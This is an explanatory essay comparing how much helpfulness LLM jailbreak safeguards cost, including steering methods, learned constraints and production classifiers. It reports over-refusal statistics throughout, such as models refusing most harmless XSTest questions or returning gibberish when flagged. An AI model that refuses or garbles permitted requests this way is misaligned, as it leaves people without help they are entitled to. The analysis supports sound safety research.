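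A model that refuses more harmless questions isn't always safer. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer harmless questions than Gemma-2-9B and also blocked about twice as many jailbreaks. The helpfulness lost by adding a safeguard is the change relative to the same model without it. On XSTest, a change of one percentage point is only two or three questions.

### Correcting or refusing with the same polytope

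When Chen and colleagues used one polytope either to correct hidden states or to refuse, the two responses could have very different costs. The attack columns average the eight fixed attacks:

| Model | MMLU, no safeguard | MMLU, correcting | MMLU, refusing | Attack success, correcting | Attack success, refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.6% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Ministral-8B | 63.4% | 63.3% | 28.5% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
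| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.7% | 52.7% | 51.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

On Ministral-8B, refusing blocked more attacks but lowered the exam score to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. That score implies that the polytope rejected about 55% of the exam questions if refusals count as wrong, or about 91% if they score like guesses. In both cases, the polytope flagged most of a harmless exam, and correcting the flagged states hardly changed the answers.

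The correction may be small on exam questions because each violated facet adds to it. A harmless question that violates one facet would then be corrected less than an attack that violates many. MMLU can also miss small effects of a method that edits text token by token, because each answer is a single letter. A small change to the hidden state may leave that letter the same but still add up to a noticeable difference over a long answer.

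Small differences between Chen and colleagues' MMLU scores are unreliable. On Qwen2-1.5B, they list 52.7% for the unprotected model but exactly 55.4% for each of five other safeguards. Tran and colleagues measured 55.7% for the unprotected model. The 52.7% may therefore come from a different test setup, which would make gaps of two or three points meaningless.

One larger result also looks wrong. With a safety reminder in the prompt, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B both scored 22.9%, which is below chance. Tran and colleagues measured 63.0% and 55.0% with a similar reminder. Two models are unlikely to get the same score that low unless something went wrong, such as the software recording the same letter for every question.

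### Does nonsense count as a successful defence?

On Ministral-8B, Chen and colleagues' corrections can produce incoherent answers, which attack success rates count as successful defences. Gibberish may be enough to stop an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon, but harmless users whose requests are wrongly flagged would get it too. After a refusal, those users would at least know what happened and could try rephrasing the question, whereas gibberish looks like a broken product. Incoherent answers also make the safeguard harder to evaluate, since a method that destroys the text can seem to have found an accurate safety boundary.

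Chen and colleagues tested ordinary conversation with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers over two turns. The average score rose from 6.00 to 6.59 on Llama2-7B and from 7.26 to 8.33 on Ministral-8B, and fell from 6.03 to 5.49 on Qwen2-1.5B. They report that all the answers were coherent and attribute the differences to fluctuations in the judge's scores. That explanation is reasonable, because a safety correction is unlikely to improve a model's conversation by a full point. But if the scores can vary that much by chance, the test can't rule out a real loss of half a point.

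The incoherence therefore seems to arise mainly under attack, when corrections are frequent. The difficult cases lie between attacks and plainly harmless questions, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's about poison. People who ask such questions are the most likely to trigger a false alarm, and grading the corrected answers for coherence as well as refusal would show what they receive. XSTest has suitable questions, but counting refusals alone would miss nonsensical answers. In Tran and colleagues' tests, the polytope lowered Ministral-8B's refusals of harmless questions from 20.4% to 15.6%, but that score doesn't measure whether the additional answers were any good.

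### What a stronger correction costs

BarrierSteer's adjustable strength makes the trade-off easy to see. These are Tran and colleagues' results on Qwen2-1.5B, averaged over several training runs:

| Strength | Adaptive attack success | Harmless XSTest questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
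| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.2 | 4.7% | 66.5% | 45.9% | 11.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.3% | 74.1% | 40.5% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

Raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers attack success by 32 points, and the model refuses only about four more of the 250 harmless questions. Raising it further to 0.1 lowers attack success by another 12 points, but the model refuses about 77 more harmless questions and loses 5 points on MMLU. At a strength of 1, the model keeps only about 40% of its lead over random guessing on MMLU.

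At a strength of 0.1, the over-refusal rate has a standard deviation of 22 points across training runs, so two operators who follow the same training procedure could get models with very different over-refusal rates.

At a strength of 1, the version of BarrierSteer that corrects only for the two most violated constraints refused 74.3% of the harmless questions, almost as many as the merged version, but it scored 54.3% on MMLU, compared with 37.8% for the merged version. Refusals therefore don't explain the merged version's poor MMLU score. Its corrections probably also disturb other information in the hidden state. Tran and colleagues recommend the merged version, which stops more of the fixed attacks, but an operator who needs a high strength might prefer the two-constraint version.

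The loss of helpfulness at a given strength also varies by model. At a strength of 0.2, Llama2-7B's refusal rate on harmless questions was 3 points higher than without a safeguard, while Ministral-8B's was 48 points higher. Ministral-8B's GSM8K score fell from 62.6% at 0.1 to 10.3% at 0.2, the next setting. On Gemma-2-9B, even a strength of 1 raised over-refusal by only 6 points, but no strength reliably protected that model against adaptive attacks. A developer therefore has to test the full range of strengths again for each new model.

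### The missing mathematics

BarrierSteer lowers Qwen2-1.5B's GSM8K score from 24.9% to 13.0% at the weakest setting, though its MMLU score doesn't change. The GSM8K drop contradicts Tran and colleagues' description of BarrierSteer as keeping the models' abilities close to those of the originals.

The corrections themselves may not have caused the damage. On the same model, adding a fixed direction gave 12.4%, the safety polytope 12.6% and removing a fixed direction 13.1%. These methods intervene very differently, and BarrierSteer should rarely intervene at all in primary-school mathematics, so they are unlikely to all do similar damage.

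A shared cause is more likely, such as a fault in the steering software or a different prompt format. Circuit breakers, which change the weights instead of steering, scored 26.7%. Running the steering software with the correction switched off would test this explanation. If the score were still about 13%, the safety correction would not be the cause of the drop. Until someone runs that test, the most reasonable interpretation is that an operator who installed BarrierSteer as tested would get a model that solves half as many of these problems.

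The further fall from 13.0% to 7.3% as the strength rises does appear to come from the corrections, because all those runs used steering.

### Other safeguards on the same questions

Tran and colleagues ran XSTest on every safeguard in their comparison. The table shows the share of harmless questions that each model refused:

| Safeguard | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
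| None added | 28.0% | 20.4% | 41.6% | 27.6% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 38.8% | 22.0% | 68.0% | 36.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 34.5% | 16.3% | 42.4% | 26.5% |
| Fixed direction added | 31.2% | 17.2% | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| Direction removed | 43.2% | 17.2% | 48.8% | 34.8% |
| ReFT-r1 | 36.8% | 15.2% | 47.3% | 76.9% |
| Safety polytope | 33.3% | 15.6% | 38.7% | 29.5% |
| BarrierSteer | 32.0% | 21.0% | 43.4% | 29.4% |

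At these settings, BarrierSteer raises over-refusal by at most 4 points, or ten questions, and the polytope raises it by at most 5 points. These are among the smaller losses of helpfulness in the table. BarrierSteer's result is more impressive because it also stopped nearly all the fixed attacks.

The safety reminder is the simplest safeguard, but it can reduce helpfulness the most. On Llama2-7B, it worked about as well as BarrierSteer against adaptive attacks, but the model refused 68% of the harmless questions, and its GSM8K score fell from 20.9% to 9.6%. On Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B, the reminder raised GSM8K scores.

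ReFT-r1 learns a single steering direction by training the model to produce desired answers. On Qwen2-1.5B, it reduced the success of fixed attacks from 23.9% to 4.2%, but the model refused 76.9% of the harmless questions. BarrierSteer reached a lower attack success rate with far fewer refusals, so stopping those attacks did not require refusing so many harmless questions.

Tran and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-9B on tasks that need longer or more careful answers. With BarrierSteer, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 65.8% to 64.9%. MT-Bench fell from 7.19 to 7.15, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, barely changed. Removing a fixed direction cut IFEval to 33.1% and MT-Bench to 4.96. These results are the best evidence that a learned constraint can leave ordinary writing intact, though they cover only one model.

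### Pushing harmless prompts less

AlphaSteer, which aims to leave harmless prompts unchanged, reduced helpfulness very little in Sheng and colleagues' tests. It kept XSTest answers and GSM8K scores close to the original and reached AlpacaEval win rates of 48.1% to 48.5% on the three models. Steering with a fixed direction gave win rates of 3.5% to 10.4%. On MATH500, a harder set of math problems, AlphaSteer changed scores by no more than 2 points.

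AdaSteer is also designed to undo refusals that the model would have made by itself. It uses one direction for refusing and another for complying, and it sets the strength of each according to where the prompt's hidden state lies. Zhao and colleagues fitted the strength of the compliance direction on harmless prompts that a model had wrongly refused. On XSTest and OKTest, a similar test, the average share of harmless questions answered rose from 94.4% to 97.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.3% to 92.8% on Gemma-2-9B, but fell from 95.0% to 91.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. AdaSteer also blocked 86% to 92% of jailbreaks, and its AlpacaEval win rates stayed above 48%. A safeguard can therefore reduce over-refusal if its designers also train it on wrongly refused prompts.

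The competing methods in these two papers are a warning about how much the cost depends on tuning. The papers share several authors, and both tested a steering method called Surgical on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Surgical on Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks blocked without it | Jailbreaks blocked with it | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | 21% | 80% | 27.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 41% | 40% | 47.9% |

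Surgical stops attacks in one paper but makes the model much less helpful, while in the other it barely reduces helpfulness and doesn't stop attacks. The papers used different jailbreaks and probably different intervention strengths. Combining the protection from the first row with the win rate from the second would make Surgical look excellent. A claim that a safeguard preserves helpfulness is informative only if the safeguard also stops attacks at the same setting.

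### How often do filters refuse in production?

AI companies can measure a filter's cost on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues quote a refusal rate of 0.38% for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. They measured 0.05% for their final system, which scored production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning that the filter ran in the background. For every million exchanges, the rates correspond to 3,800 and 500 refusals:

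| System | Refusals per million exchanges |
|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers, as reported in 2025 | 3,800 |
| The same design, rebuilt for comparison | 730 |
| One exchange classifier | 380 |
| Small text classifier, then a large one | 360 |
| Probe, then a large text classifier | 500 |

Little of the improvement came from the new design. Rebuilding the old design had already removed 3,070 of the 3,800 refusals, probably through different training and thresholds. The final system uses less compute than the text cascade before it but refuses somewhat more.

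The final rate of 0.05% is tiny for an average user. Somebody who sends 20 messages a day would be refused about four times a year, compared with about 28 times at 0.38%. But the refusals won't be spread evenly, because the filter targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Suppose 1% of traffic concerns related science and all the refusals fall there. Then 5% of those exchanges would end in a refusal, and a biologist could find the filter a serious nuisance while most customers never notice it. The probe's tendency to flag harmless scientific questions adds to this concern. A refusal rate for working scientists would be more informative than the rate for everyone.

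Some of the 500 blocked exchanges may be real attempts to get help with a weapon, so the filter blocks at most 500 harmless exchanges and possibly far fewer.

### Why 0.05% and 30% can't be compared

The 0.05% of production traffic that Anthropic's filter refuses can't be compared directly with the 30% of XSTest that a steered model refuses, because the two rates are measured on different kinds of requests. Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's questions to resemble dangerous requests, while production traffic consists mostly of requests that no sensible safeguard would flag. If one exchange in a thousand resembled an XSTest question, a model that refused 30% of those and nothing else would refuse 0.03% of all traffic, which is less than the filter refuses.

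The two measurements also cover different things. XSTest's prompts cover many kinds of harm, from violence to drugs, so a filter that targets only weapons of mass destruction could allow nearly all of them and still block chemists' legitimate questions. The production figure counts only the filter's refusals, whereas an XSTest score for a steered model includes refusals the underlying model would have made anyway.

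A fairer test would use the same set of ordinary conversations for every safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues already test their classifiers on the WildChat conversations. An operator could tune BarrierSteer in the same way, raising its strength until the model refused one more conversation in a thousand than before. But if a method edits answers, matching its refusal rate to another safeguard's would not show that the two are equally helpful. Judges would also have to compare the answers it gave with the original model's, because a user who gets a slightly worse answer sees no refusal to report.
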